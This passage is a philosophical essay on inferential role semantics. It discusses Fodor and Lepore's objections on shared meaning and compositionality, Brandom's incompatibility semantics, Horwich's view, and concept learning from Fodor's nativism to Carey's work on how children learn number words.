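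Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity of meaning would be much use even if we could measure it. When two things are similar, they are similar in some particular respect, and it can matter a great deal which. A man on his deathbed is in a state similar to being dead, but he isn't dead. Zircons look like diamonds, but a person who wants a diamond won't settle for a zircon.

If Rutherford's "electron" meant only something similar to ours, "electrons orbit the nucleus" could have been true in his sense and false in ours, and we might not be disagreeing with him about orbits. To contradict each other, both sides must at least be using the word for the same particles.

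### Matching whole networks

One answer to the circularity objection is to compare words instead of concepts. Brandom points out that he and Rutherford both go from the word "electron" to the word "charge", whatever each of them means by those words. We can check this without assuming they share any concepts. Brigandt gives a similar reply.

However, speakers can use different words for the same concept, as English and French physicists do with "electron" and "électron". They can also use the same word for different concepts, as a dentist and an engineer do with "bridge". So Brandom borrows the American philosopher Donald Davidson's idea that we interpret someone by pairing her words with ours in whatever way best preserves the pattern of inferences. If we can't match every inference, we understand her only partly.

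Such a pairing can start from the structure of the networks alone. Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, cites Carnap's example of a railway map. Even if the station names were missing, we could often identify a station by how many lines meet there and where they lead. Brigandt mentions a computer algorithm by Goldstone and Rogosky that translates between two systems of concepts using only the connections within each.

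This shows that we can look for counterparts without already knowing which concepts two people share. But if a map has two branch lines with the same shape, we can't tell them apart by shape. Similarly, if the student swapped "electron" with "positron", "positive" with "negative", and the name of every other particle with that of its antiparticle, nearly all the laws she accepts would still hold. So the pattern of those laws gives us little reason to translate Rutherford's "electron" as "electron" rather than "positron". A better reason is that electrons are the particles that flow through our wires.

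Rapaport would resist bringing in the wires, because he argues that we can explain how a thinker understands language without links to outside objects. He describes a computer program called Cassie, which understands a speaker's word "round" by linking it to a place in its own network. He may be right about what goes on inside Cassie, but the positron case suggests that the network doesn't determine which things the words are about.

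### Anchoring the networks

Brandom does use links between language and the world. He and Rutherford would both apply "electron" when they see lightning, which is an entry move. They would also both avoid touching a bare piece of metal that they thought was carrying a strong current of electrons, which is an exit move. We can describe these moves without first deciding what either of them means by "electron".

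A simple calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose we measure how similar a word's meaning is for two people by multiplying two numbers: the share of their inferences with the word that match in wording, and the average similarity of the other words in those inferences. If the share is a half for every word, and each word's similarity is s, then

s = ½ × s,

which is true only if s = 0. This is the circularity objection in numbers: no word can have a similar meaning unless some other word already does.

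Now suppose that entry and exit moves give a third of the other words exactly the same meaning for both people, so that their similarity is 1. For the remaining words,

s = ½ × (⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × s),

and s is a quarter. The anchored words therefore make the others similar as well, and nobody had to assume that "electron" itself had a shared meaning.

The anchors alone can't distinguish every word. Lightning can prompt a physicist to say "electron", "charge" or "current", so we need the network to tell these words apart. Together, the network and the anchors give a reasonable account of partly shared roles.

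An atomist can still ask why the anchored words should be special. In their 1999 paper, Fodor and Lepore put this question to Paul Churchland, who treats concepts as positions in a space with dimensions such as colour. If the redness dimension gets its meaning from a causal link with red things, they ask, why shouldn't "dog" get its meaning from a causal link with dogs? For "electron", an inferentialist can answer that people saw lightning for thousands of years without thinking about electrons, and that Rutherford connected the two only because he accepted a theory. An atomist could reply that the theory set up the link but isn't part of the word's meaning.

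### Brandom on communication

Brandom also argues that people can communicate without having the same meanings in their heads. He rejects the view, which he traces to John Locke, that a speaker's words succeed if they produce the speaker's idea in the hearer. He compares conversation to Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers dancing. Unlike soldiers marching in step, they make different movements, with Fred going forward while Ginger goes backward, but they are doing one dance together.

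In Brandom's game of keeping score, a hearer has to follow two sets of consequences. Suppose a hunter points at an animal and says that it is a deer, while his companion can see that it is a horse. From the hunter's beliefs, she works out that he may shoot. From her own, she works out that if he does, he will probably hit a horse. She could describe his belief in two ways:

- He believes that the animal is a deer.
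- He believes of a horse that it is a deer.

The hunter would accept the first description, which philosophers call a *de dicto* report. The second is a *de re* report, which uses the companion's view of what the hunter is talking about. The student can also give a *de re* report by saying that Rutherford believed, of particles that have no orbits, that they orbit the nucleus.

Whiting argues that such reports can't explain how people understand each other. In his example, Sophie says that the car is parked in the garage, but doesn't know that it ran over the cat. Someone who does know can describe her as claiming, of the vehicle that hit the cat, that it is parked in the garage. To say this, he must already know which vehicle she was talking about. "Parked" and "garage" also have slightly different roles for the two of them. He can't solve this by moving those words into the "of" part too,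 because then the report would contain no claim.

Whiting concludes that Brandom's speakers are dancing alongside each other but not together. This seems to underrate the hunter's companion, who takes his beliefs into account and may shout in time to save the horse. But she can do this only because she already has a good idea of what he means by "deer". Brandom describes what people can do once they understand each other, but he may not explain how they reach that understanding.

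### Norms that nobody fully knows

Brandom rejects step 5 because he thinks using a word is like playing a counter in a game, where a move can have consequences the player doesn't know about. Anyone who calls a coin copper is committed to its melting at about 1,084 degrees, even if she has never heard this figure, because her commitments depend on what really follows from the coin's being copper. On this view, Rutherford and the student share a concept because the same things really follow from "x is an electron" for both of them, even though they disagree about what those things are.

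Fodor and Lepore object that people who disagree about an inference also disagree about the norms. If one person thinks that "dog" implies "animal" and another doesn't, they accept different rules for "dog", so we have to ask which rules count. Brandom can answer that the correct rules count, whether or not anyone accepts them.

But nobody knows all the correct rules. Brandom counts the inference from lightning to thunder among those that contribute to meaning, and Fodor and Lepore reply that its reliability depends on the laws of meteorology, not on how people play a language game. If having a concept meant mastering every inference of this kind, they say, "only God has any concepts". Brandom doesn't require that much, because a speaker can be bound by rules she hasn't learned yet, as a beginner at chess is. But he still has to say how many of the rules a person must know to understand a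 word.

Whiting thinks that relying on what really follows also loses distinctions that inferentialism was supposed to explain. The same animals have hearts and kidneys, so whatever we correctly infer about creatures with hearts is also true of creatures with kidneys. Brandom can deal with this example by including inferences about hypothetical cases, because an animal with a heart could have lacked kidneys. "Table salt" and "sodium chloride" are harder for him, since nothing could be one without being the other. If what really follows is the same for both, they have the same role, and Brandom can't use their roles to explain why a cook might accept "table salt dissolves" and doubt "sodium chloride dissolves". He would have to appeal to the inferences the cook herself makes, which differ from person to person.

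### Scientific progress

If Brandom is right about norms, scientists make progress when the inferences they accept get closer to the correct ones. On this view, Rutherford's use of "electron" already committed him to denying that electrons have orbits, although he believed they do. This explains how later physicists could correct him.

Explaining meaning by what really follows from a claim works less well for words that turn out to stand for nothing. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. There is no phlogiston, so it is hard to say what really followed from "this metal contains phlogiston". Yet the chemists who argued about it seem to have understood each other.

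Quine's view that communication needs only shared reference has the same difficulty with phlogiston, and it can also leave out changes that matter to scientists. Brigandt notes that a concept can change while the word's reference stays the same. He argues that the molecular concept of a gene supports kinds of explanation that the older Mendelian concept doesn't. Gregor Mendel's followers used genes to explain how traits pass from parents to offspring, while molecular biologists can also use them to explain how cells make proteins.

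Brigandt counts such a change as progress if it gives scientists new kinds of knowledge that their field needs. He thinks no deep fact settles whether the result is a new concept or a new version of the old one, and he is willing to decide case by case. This is a sensible way to write the history of genetics. But to say that molecular biologists explain inheritance better than Mendel's followers did, we have to assume that both were talking about inheritance. It therefore seems best to use shared reference to explain how scientists can disagree, and changes in inferential role to explain what they learn to do with a word.

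### How much do people's concepts differ?

The argument for holism relies on differences between people, and psychologists have tried to measure them. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked each about one of ten common animals or one of ten American politicians, with half the people in each group. Each person answered 36 similarity questions, such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" They answered every question twice and also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

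People gave the same answer the second time in 88 per cent of cases, so they weren't choosing at random. But two different people agreed only about half the time.

The researchers then used a statistical model to sort people into groups with similar answers. The model favoured fewer groups and allowed for people sometimes contradicting themselves. It found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. To estimate how many more groups a larger sample would reveal, the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. They conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning. The chance that two random people were in the same group ranged from about 14 to 70 per cent for the animals and from 13 to 33 per cent for the politicians.

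People were mostly unaware of this. They tended to expect about two-thirds of others to agree with them, even when almost nobody else had given the same answer. Their guesses rose only on questions where nearly everyone agreed.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes or no to questions such as "Is a finch smart?" The number of groups was similar. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and don't have feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that people might differ in what they mean by the describing words and not in their concepts of the animals. Fodor and Lepore raised the same difficulty about counting shared inferences. We can compare two people's beliefs about seals only if we know that they mean the same by "graceful".

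The study supports step 4, because it found stable differences even with familiar animals and fairly crude questions, but it doesn't establish step 5. One person may think that a penguin is more like a chicken because both are birds, and another that it is more like a whale because both swim in cold seas. They could still agree on exactly which animals are penguins, and an atomist would say that they have the same concept but are thinking about different facts. We can count this as a difference in meaning only if we already assume that such comparisons help to fix what "penguin" means. The groups also don't show that many people share exactly the same meaning, because the model groups people whose answers are similar enough.

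The wrong guesses about agreement are awkward for Brandom. If people communicate by keeping track of how others' beliefs differ from their own, they should be better at judging when others will disagree. Yet conversations about penguins usually seem to go well. Perhaps people keep track only of differences that affect what they are doing, as the hunter's companion did. Marti and colleagues suggest instead that, at least in political arguments, people often talk past each other without realising it.

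## "Pet fish": do inferential roles combine as meanings do?

Most people have opinions about penguins, but hardly anybody has one about penguins that collect umbrellas. English speakers still understand that phrase the first time they hear it, and they could understand an unlimited number of other new phrases. Philosophers call this feature of language productivity.

Productivity would be hard to explain if people had to learn the meaning of each sentence separately. Ten names and ten verbs like "loves" give 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 sentences of the form "Ann loves Bob", but a learner needs only the twenty words and one way to combine them. If she also learns to put "Cara thinks that" in front of any sentence, she can build as many sentences as she likes. Donald Davidson argued in 1965 that people could learn such a language only if a finite theory could state what all its sentences mean.

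Languages are also systematic, which means that anyone who understands "Ann loves Bob" can understand "Bob loves Ann". "John calculated the answer" looks like an exception, because "The answer calculated John" is hard to make sense of. Fodor and Lepore reply that if there is such a thought, English can express it in exactly those words, and if there isn't, there is nothing that English fails to express.

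The usual explanation of both features is the principle of compositionality, that the meanings of a phrase's parts and the way they combine determine what the phrase means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), once we have settled these, we have "no more leeway regarding the meaning of the whole". *The Case for Compositionality* (Szabó 2008) notes that people always take the principle to include an unspoken "that's all". So a speaker's opinions about penguins can affect what "penguins that collect umbrellas" means only by affecting what one of the words means.

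Some philosophers reject compositionality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they cite phrases whose meaning seems to depend on the speaker's intentions or the setting, even though the meanings of the parts don't. "Red pen", for example, can mean a pen with red ink or one with a red case. But Fodor and Lepore call compositionality non-negotiable, and most inferentialists accept it.

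### Brown cows and pet fish

Suppose Ada thinks brown cows are dangerous, but not cows in general or brown things in general. When she hears that Bessie is a brown cow, she infers that Bessie is a brown animal, because "cow" implies "animal", and that Bessie is not a green cow, because "brown" implies "not green". She also infers that Bessie is dangerous, but this doesn't come from either word. Fodor and Lepore conclude that the role of "brown cow" depends partly on what people believe about brown cows, and so not only on the roles of "brown" and "cow".

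They think that defining roles by degrees of confidence, as Hartry Field did, makes no difference. Suppose Ada and Ben agree that their county contains 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, including ten brown cows. Ada thinks nine of the brown cows are dangerous and all the other cows and brown things are harmless. Ben thinks nine white cows and nine brown bears are dangerous, but none of the brown cows are.

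| How likely is it to be dangerous, if it is … | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| a cow? | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| brown? | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| a brown cow? | 90% | 0% |

Ada and Ben give the same answers about cows and about brown things, so those answers can't determine what they say about brown cows.

Fodor and Lepore's other well-known example comes from "The Pet Fish and the Red Herring" (1996), which argues against the theory that concepts are stereotypes, or summaries of what typical members of a kind are like. A typical pet is furry, and a typical fish is grey and lives in the sea. But a typical pet fish is a goldfish, which is orange and lives in a tank.

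The example is also a problem for inferentialists who count defeasible inferences as part of a word's role. Ada infers from "it is a pet" that it is probably furry, but she doesn't infer this from "it is a pet fish". The roles of the two words may explain why, because the inference from "fish" to "not furry" is stronger than the inference from "pet" to "furry". She could even infer that it lives in a tank, since pets live with their owners and fish live in water. But nothing about the role of "pet" or "fish" would lead her to expect it to be orange.

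The full argument against inferentialism goes like this:

1. The meanings of a phrase's parts, and the way they combine, determine the phrase's meaning.
2. The inferential roles of its parts, and the way they combine, don't determine its inferential role.
3. So an expression's meaning is not its whole inferential role.
4. Roles made up only of analytic inferences would combine in the right way.
5. There are no analytic inferences.
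6. So an expression's meaning is not a role of that kind either.

Fodor and Lepore support step 4 by arguing that, for an inferentialist, compositional inferences and analytic inferences are the same. If the roles of "brown" and "cow" are enough to justify the inference from "brown cow" to "brown animal", and these roles are what the words mean, then the words' meanings justify the inference, which makes it analytic. They complain that analyticity, meaning and compositionality then rely on one another, "doing one another's wash".

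Step 5 is Quine's conclusion, and compositionality seems to count against it. If the meaning of "brown cow" comes from the meanings of "brown" and "cow", it is hard to deny that "brown cow" implies "brown" by virtue of meaning alone. Fodor and Lepore grant this, but point out that it covers only inferences from a phrase to its parts. Neither "animal" nor "dangerous" is part of the phrase "brown cow", so compositionality doesn't explain why the inference to "animal" should belong to the phrase's meaning and the inference to "dangerous" shouldn't.

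They also criticise the idea that inferences can be analytic to different degrees, which is close to Chalmers's suggestion about "bachelor". They say that compositionality would then come in degrees too, and people would only "sort of" understand new sentences. This doesn't seem to follow, because Ada can know perfectly well who loves whom in "Bob loves Ann" even if nobody can say to what degree "he wants her to be happy" belongs to the meaning of "loves".

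### Keeping beliefs out of the role

The simplest reply is that only the meaning-constitutive part of a role has to combine. "Brown cow" inherits "animal" from "cow", while "dangerous" is no part of what either word means. On Peacocke's test, for instance, the inference to "dangerous" doesn't count because Ada accepts it on the basis of something else she believes. If Boghossian is right that a constitutive inference needn't be valid, an inferentialist can give this reply without accepting analytic inferences. But the reply depends on having a way to choose the constitutive inferences, and none of the available ways works for every word.

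It also leaves open how to handle constitutive inferences that have exceptions. If "fragile" implies by default that a thing will break when dropped, "fragile but well padded" should not inherit that inference. So the theory needs rules for when one word's default overrides another's. Guillermo Del Pinal defends a view that could help. He holds that most words have components of meaning that affect how the word combines with others but don't determine what it applies to.

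McCullagh, in *Do inferential roles compose?*, explains the inference about brown cows by a belief together with the roles of "if" and "and":

1. If Bessie is brown and Bessie is a cow, then Bessie is dangerous. (Ada's belief)
2. Bessie is brown and Bessie is a cow. (because she is a brown cow)
3. So Bessie is dangerous. (from 1 and 2, by modus ponens)

On this account, "brown cow" needs no special rule. But we could explain the inference from "cow" to "animal" in the same way, by a belief that all cows are animals. Sellars opposed this hidden-premise view for words like "gold". If it were right about every inference, only logical words would need inferential roles. So even with McCullagh's explanation, we still need to separate meaning from belief.

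For speakers who lack the logical words to state such a belief, McCullagh suggests putting the inference into the role of "brown", as a rule that "brown" implies "dangerous" when the sentence also says that the thing is a cow. The rule looks bizarre, but he points out that ordinary rules have restrictions too. "John's suit is brown" implies that it is coloured, while "Nothing in Gerald's room is brown" doesn't imply that nothing in the room is coloured. The rule could equally go into the role of "cow". McCullagh doesn't think the choice matters, since logicians can derive the same theorems from different axioms.

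Field's roles already contain information of this kind. For Ada, the role of "it is brown" includes how confident she would be that a thing is brown if it were a cow, and if it were a dangerous cow. With these numbers, Bayes's theorem gives the answer that seemed to be missing:

P(dangerous | brown cow) = P(brown | dangerous cow) × P(dangerous | cow) ÷ P(brown | cow)

For Ada this is 1 × 0.009 ÷ 0.01 = 0.9, or 90 per cent. For Ben, P(brown | dangerous cow) is 0, so the answer is 0.

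Step 2 of the argument is therefore false if roles contain enough information. But Ada's opinion about cows is then part of her role for "brown". If she gets over her fear, the role changes, and until then she and Ben have different roles for a simple colour word. McCullagh accepts that such roles are not what we ordinarily call meanings. They also do little to explain productivity, because people can understand "brown cow" before they have any opinion about brown cows.

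### Horwich on how sentences get their meanings

Paul Horwich thinks the argument rests on a mistake. In *Deflating compositionality* (2001), he says that compositionality does not constrain theories of word meaning at all. *A fresh look at compositionality* uses the example "Mars rotates". On his theory, "Mars" and "rotates" each get their meaning from their basic use. The sentence has no basic use of its own, and means what it does simply because it results from applying a word that means *rotates* to a word that means *Mars*.

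Fodor and Lepore assume that if a word's meaning is its use or inferential role, then a sentence's meaning must be its use or role too. Horwich calls this the Uniformity Assumption and rejects it. He compares a sentence to a physical system, whose behaviour we can explain by the laws governing its parts and how they fit together. Similarly, the basic uses of words help explain what people do with a sentence, including what they infer from it. On this view, Ada's inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" is something she does with the phrase, and it can depend on her beliefs without affecting what the phrase means.

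Horwich admits that this puts him at odds with nearly everyone in formal semantics, who take a sentence's meaning to be its truth condition. He replies with a version of Frege's puzzle, in which replacing "water" with "H₂O" changes what a sentence means but not when it is true.

In *Why Compositionality Won't Go Away*, Fodor and Lepore answer an earlier version of his theory, which also said that understanding a sentence is just understanding its parts and knowing how they combine. They object with a sentence made up entirely of "dog" and "dogs". A shorter example of the same kind is "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs." To dog someone is to follow him closely, so the sentence means that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. A reader can know both words and the grammar and still have to work this out. Similarly, someone who knows that she started with three dollars in the bank, paid in two and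 took out one has all the information she needs to work out her balance, but she still has to do the sum.

Horwich replied that if understanding English takes inference, so does understanding whatever language we make those inferences in, which leads to a regress like the one Harman raised about "Snow is white". Fodor and Lepore answered that people don't need to interpret the language they think in, because they only have to think in it.

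They seem right that understanding can take work, but as they say, this doesn't show what kind of thing a word's meaning is. For that they rely on two other facts. "John snores" and "John swims" are both about John, and practically nobody understands "dogs bark" without understanding "dogs" and "bark". They call the second fact reverse compositionality, and explain it by saying that a sentence's meaning contains the meanings of its words. From this they conclude that the meanings of words and sentences are the same kind of thing.

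That doesn't follow, because a whole can contain parts that are a different kind of thing from itself, as a wall contains bricks. On Horwich's theory, the meaning of "dogs bark" also contains the meanings of its words, so anyone who understands the sentence from the way it is constructed must understand "dogs" and "bark".

Fodor and Lepore are more persuasive when they say that a word must contribute the same meaning wherever it occurs, since otherwise understanding "John" in "John snores" would not help us understand "John swims". This rules out stereotypes as meanings, because typical swimming involves fins for a flounder but not for John. Horwich's basic uses can pass this test, as long as a word keeps the same basic use in every sentence.

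An inferentialist can therefore accept that whole roles don't combine, and say that words have inferential roles while phrases get their meanings from how they are constructed. But she then has to give up the claim that a sentence's meaning is its inferential role, which is a real concession for someone like Brandom, whose account starts with sentences.

### Three sentences about Bessie

Brandom kept the roles of sentences and gave up compositionality instead. His *Between Saying and Doing* (2008) sets out a formal theory, incompatibility semantics. *Revisiting Brandom's Incompatibility Semantics* (Fermüller and Hafner, 2022) explains and criticises it. The theory starts from a list of which sets of simple sentences are incoherent, meaning that their members are incompatible when taken together. The only condition on the list is that adding sentences to an incoherent set never makes it coherent.

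Two sets of sentences are incompatible if combining them gives an incoherent set. A sentence's content is everything incompatible with it. One sentence implies another if everything incompatible with the second is also incompatible with the first. For example, "Pedro is a donkey" implies "Pedro is a mammal", because anything that rules out his being a mammal also rules out his being a donkey.

The theory has these clauses for "and" and "not":

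- Adding "A and B" to a set makes it incoherent exactly when adding both A and B would.
- Adding "not A" to a set makes it incoherent exactly when the set implies A.

To see how this works, take three sentences:

- p: Bessie is brown.
- q: Bessie is a cow.
- r: Bessie is harmless.

These sentences form eight sets, counting the empty one. Ada thinks that brown cows are dangerous, so {p, q, r} is incoherent for her and the other seven are coherent. Ben doesn't think they are dangerous, so all eight are coherent for him.

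| Sentence | What it rules out for Ada | What it rules out for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| p | neither q nor r | neither q nor r |
| q | neither p nor r | neither p nor r |
| p and q | r | nothing |

Taken separately, p and q rule out the same sentences for Ada as for Ben, but "p and q" doesn't. So we can't work out what "p and q" rules out from what each part rules out alone. We can still compute it from simpler sentences by applying the clause for "and" and looking up {p, q, r} on the original list.

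The clause for "not" then gives Ada's inference. Only p and q together rule out r, so a set implies r only if adding p and q would make it incoherent. That happens only when the set already contains r. So "not r" is incompatible only with sets containing r, and adding "p and q" to any of those makes it incoherent. Therefore, for Ada, "p and q" implies "not r", that is, a brown cow is not harmless.

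Brandom concludes that a theory can be holistic and still let us compute the content of each complex sentence from the contents of simpler ones. He takes this to answer the charge that nobody could learn such a language. But how holistic the theory is depends on what we include in a sentence's content. Brandom's definition includes sets of sentences as well as single ones, so Ada's content for p already contains the set {q, r}, from which we can tell that "p and q" rules out r. As with McCullagh's rule for "brown", the content of the part already includes how it behaves in combination.

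Fermüller and Hafner find a more serious problem with "not". To decide whether a set of sentences implies A, we have to check every set in the language, including those that contain the new sentence "not A", so the clause defining "not" can be circular. Brandom avoids the circle by requiring that new sentences leave the old implications unchanged.

This requirement has strange results. Suppose a language has only the sentences "It is raining in Vienna" and "It is raining in New York", and they are compatible. No sentence in the language rules out either one, so it is vacuously true that whatever rules out one also rules out the other. By Brandom's definition, each sentence then implies the other. If we add "It is not raining in Vienna", it has to be incompatible with "It is raining in New York". For the same reason, "Bessie is brown" would rule out "Bessie is not harmless" for Ben.

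We can remove the oddity by starting with more sentences, such as "It is dry in Vienna" and "It is dry in New York". Rain in New York then no longer implies rain in Vienna, because dry weather in Vienna rules out rain in Vienna but not rain in New York. English has plenty of such contrasting sentences, so the problem may be less serious for English than for a language with two sentences. Still, it shows that Brandom's method works properly only if the simple sentences already provide the right contrasts, and his axioms don't require that.

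The theory also fails for pet fish. Porello (2010), in *Incompatibility Semantics from Agreement*, argues that it can't represent defeasible reasoning. If we treat "it is a pet" and "it has no fur" as incoherent because pets normally have fur, then adding "it is a fish" leaves the set incoherent, and nobody could coherently claim to have a pet goldfish. Hlobil and Brandom's later theory avoids this by allowing a good implication to fail when a premise is added.

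### From sentences to words

Incompatibility semantics explains how people understand new sentences built with "and" and "not", but not how they learn the list it starts from. With n simple sentences, there are 2ⁿ sets to classify. Twenty sentences give more than a million sets, and the 1,000 sentences of the form "Ann loves Bob" give a 302-digit number of sets. The condition about adding sentences saves some work, but nobody could learn such a list one set at a time.

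"Ann loves Bob" and "Bob loves Ann" are also simple sentences, so the clauses for "and" and "not" can't explain why anyone who understands one can understand the other. Brandom needs an account of words to explain this. He thinks that when a community settles the correct use of some sentences, it settles the use of the words in them, and so the use of all the other sentences that people can make from those words. Fodor and Lepore reply that he attempts only a small part of this, picking out names and similar expressions by their inferential behaviour.

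Brandom tests whether words are names by replacing one with another and checking whether the inference holds in both directions. We can infer "Ann moves" from "Ann walks" but not the reverse, so "walks" and "moves" are not names. If Ann is Dr Smith, we can infer "Dr Smith walks" from "Ann walks" and vice versa. As McCullagh reports, Fodor and Lepore object that "Father was at Magdalen" implies "Father was at Oxford", because Magdalen is an Oxford college, but the reverse inference fails even though "Magdalen" and "Oxford" are both names.

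An inferentialist could explain systematicity without a perfect test for names. She could say that the role of "loves" consists of inference patterns with gaps, such as the one from "x loves y" to "x cares what happens to y". A child who has learned this pattern from sentences like "Ann loves Bob" and "Cara loves Dan" can fill the gaps with names in any order, so she will know what to infer from "Bob loves Ann" when she first hears it. But the child must already be able to tell the names from the verb, and the pattern doesn't explain how she does that.

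In a later reply to Brandom, Fodor and Lepore allow that children may learn whole sentences before words, but insist that a sentence still gets its meaning from its words. An inferentialist who explains "loves" by patterns of inference can agree, as Horwich would, that "Bob loves Ann" gets its meaning from its words. She then disagrees with Fodor and Lepore about what gives "loves" its meaning.

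## Number words: how could anyone learn a new concept?

A child can learn the inferences that "loves" licenses only if she already knows the other words in them, such as "cares". She had to learn those words too, so an inferentialist has to explain where learning starts. If the concept of love depends partly on the concept of caring, and caring depends partly on love, it seems that a child can't acquire either one first.

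Referential theorists don't have this problem, because on their view a child could acquire concepts one at a time. But in *The Language of Thought* (1975), Jerry Fodor raised a different problem for everybody. He argued that people can learn a concept only by building it from concepts they already have. He concluded that most concepts, even that of a carburettor, must be innate because they can't be built this way.

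### Fodor's argument

In *Radical Concept Nativism* (2002), Laurence and Margolis explain the argument with a typical learning experiment. An experimenter shows Ada a series of cards, asks whether each one is "flurg", and tells her whether she is right. A card with a green circle is flurg, so she guesses that the word means circle, but a card with a red circle turns out not to be flurg. Eventually she guesses that "flurg" means green, and from then on she makes no mistakes. To make that guess, she must already have had the concept green, so she has learned a new word but no new concept.

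It is different if "flurg" means "green or square". Ada may never have thought about things that are green or square, but she can put the concept together from the concepts green, square and or. Fodor's argument therefore allows people to learn complex concepts. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Miracles aside, people either learn a concept or have it innately.
2. They learn concepts by forming hypotheses and testing them.
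3. To form a hypothesis about a new concept, they must build it from concepts they already have.
4. They can't build most of the concepts that single words express, because most words have no definition.
5. So most of the concepts that single words express are innate.

Fodor supported step 4 by arguing that attempts to define the verb "paint" fail. "Cover with paint" won't do, because an exploding paint factory may cover the spectators with paint without painting them. Adding that a person must do the covering doesn't help, because someone who kicks over a bucket and covers her shoes with paint hasn't painted them. Michelangelo covered the Sistine Chapel's ceiling with paint on purpose, but he was painting a picture on it, not painting the ceiling. If we require that the painter's main aim be to cover the surface, Michelangelo would count as painting the tip of his brush whenever he dips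 it. Laurence and Margolis point out that some of these descriptions may sound odd for reasons unrelated to the meaning of "paint".

Adults know at least 60,000 words, so on Fodor's view they would have tens of thousands of innate concepts. Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have given people concepts of carburettors and bureaucrats in advance. That is a good reason to reject Fodor's conclusion, but as Laurence and Margolis say, it doesn't show which step of his argument is wrong. Fodor later suggested that people may acquire concepts by some brute process in the brain, so that the concepts would be neither learned nor innate. Laurence and Margolis find this no more helpful, because it doesn't explain why meeting dogs should give people the concept of a dog.

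### A first physics course

Block thinks a learner can acquire a new concept without guessing a definition. His example is his first physics course, which introduced "energy", "momentum", "acceleration" and "mass" more or less at once. Nobody defined these terms in words he already knew. He learned how they were related to one another and to some familiar words, and above all how to get the right numerical answers to questions.

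Such a course teaches, among other things, that force equals mass times acceleration. A student who reads that a force of 10 newtons acts on a mass of 2 kilograms learns to write that the acceleration is 5 metres per second squared. She can also work out the mass from the force and the acceleration. At first she may do this without much idea of what a force is. With practice, she learns to set up problems herself, notice impossible answers, and apply the equation to a shopping trolley.

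Block counts this in favour of inferentialism because it is what the theory would lead us to expect. If having the concept of mass means having a word or mental symbol with the right role, a student acquires the concept when her word or symbol comes to have that role. Block doesn't claim to know how people actually learn, and he allows that they may sometimes link a new word to an old concept, but his argument requires only that they could learn without doing so.

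The example also suggests where learning can start. "Force" and "mass" depend on each other, but a student can learn them together instead of mastering one first. How well this works depends on how many concepts she has to learn at once. Laurence and Margolis point out that if a concept's role included its links to nearly every other concept, a student couldn't acquire any concept without acquiring them all. A molecularist can say that she needs only a small group of concepts, but then has to say which links belong to a concept's role.

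Even a small group takes time to learn. A student may learn about force in September and energy in November. Her word "force" seems to have part of its role already in September and to gain the rest as the course goes on, since it would be strange to say that she had no concept of force until November. If so, people can have a concept to a greater or lesser degree, which many inferentialists have other reasons to accept.

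### Learning what a dog is

Laurence and Margolis agree that Block found a possibility Fodor overlooked, but they deny that it gives inferentialism an advantage. They think every theory of concepts should explain how a person could come to meet its conditions for having a concept. They offer such an explanation for Fodor's own theory, on which a mental symbol means dog because dogs reliably cause it. A large cat on a dark night may cause it too, but only because the symbol already responds to dogs.

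Margolis (1998), in *How to Acquire a Concept*, compares a concept to a file in a filing system. For an inferentialist, the information inside the file determines what its label should be. For Fodor, the file's connection to things outside the system determines the label, but the information can help maintain that connection. Margolis calls whatever maintains the connection a sustaining mechanism.

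Suppose a child sees a dog for the first time and opens a new mental file, where she records its shape, movement and sound. She tends to assume that animals of one kind share some hidden nature, so she will remove something from the file if it turns out to be a toy. Dogs therefore come to activate the file reliably, and by Fodor's own standard she has the concept of a dog, even though she didn't define it and wasn't born with it.

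Experiments suggest that children have the tendencies this account requires. Barbara Landau and her colleagues showed children an oddly shaped object and called it "a dax". Three-year-olds agreed that 95 per cent of new objects with the same shape were daxes, but only 60 per cent of those with a different shape. Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman asked four- and five-year-olds to imagine taking away a dog's insides or its fur. The children were more likely to say it would stop being a dog if it lost its insides than if it lost its fur. They made no such distinction for a jar.

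An inferentialist could adopt the same account and say that having the concept consists in the child's dispositions to sort and correct. But then a zoologist who identifies dogs by their DNA would have a different concept from the child, whereas for Fodor both have the concept as long as dogs activate their files. Either way, the fact that people can learn concepts doesn't tell us which theory is right.

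### How children learn to count

The psychologist Susan Carey has tried to show how learning a role works for a real set of words, the numerals. She accepts a two-factor theory like Block's. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, she says that role alone gives logical words their content, and that it matters most for mathematical symbols.

On her account, infants already have connected groups of concepts for objects, people's goals and causes, so they never have to acquire a first concept on its own. They also have three abilities related to number. They can keep track of up to three or four individual objects, and they can estimate the sizes of larger sets, though not well enough to tell 10 from 11. The third ability is part of language and lets them learn the difference between "a dog" and "some dogs". None of these abilities includes a symbol for exactly ten.

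American middle-class children can recite the beginning of the count list soon after their second birthday, while pointing at objects. To find out what they understand, psychologists use the give-a-number task, developed by Karen Wynn. *The Development of Subitizing in Bilingual Children* describes a recent version. An experimenter asks a child to put one of ten small objects, such as almonds or coins, on a plate, and then asks for two. Each time the child succeeds, the experimenter asks for one more, up to six, and each time she fails, for one fewer. She can count the objects afterwards and correct herself. To show that she knows a number, she has to give that many objects at least 67 per cent of the times she is asked.

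The results are surprising to anyone who has heard a two-year-old count. As *Transparent number-naming system gives only limited advantage for preschooler's numerical development* reports, many three-year-olds who could count to "five" couldn't hand over five objects. Children go through the same stages in order:

| Stage | Asked for one | Asked for two | Asked for three | Asked for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
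| "One"-knower | gives 1 | gives several | gives several | gives several |
| "Two"-knower | gives 1 | gives 2 | gives several | gives several |
| "Three"-knower | gives 1 | gives 2 | gives 3 | gives several |
| Cardinal-principle knower | gives 1 | gives 2 | gives 3 | gives 5 |

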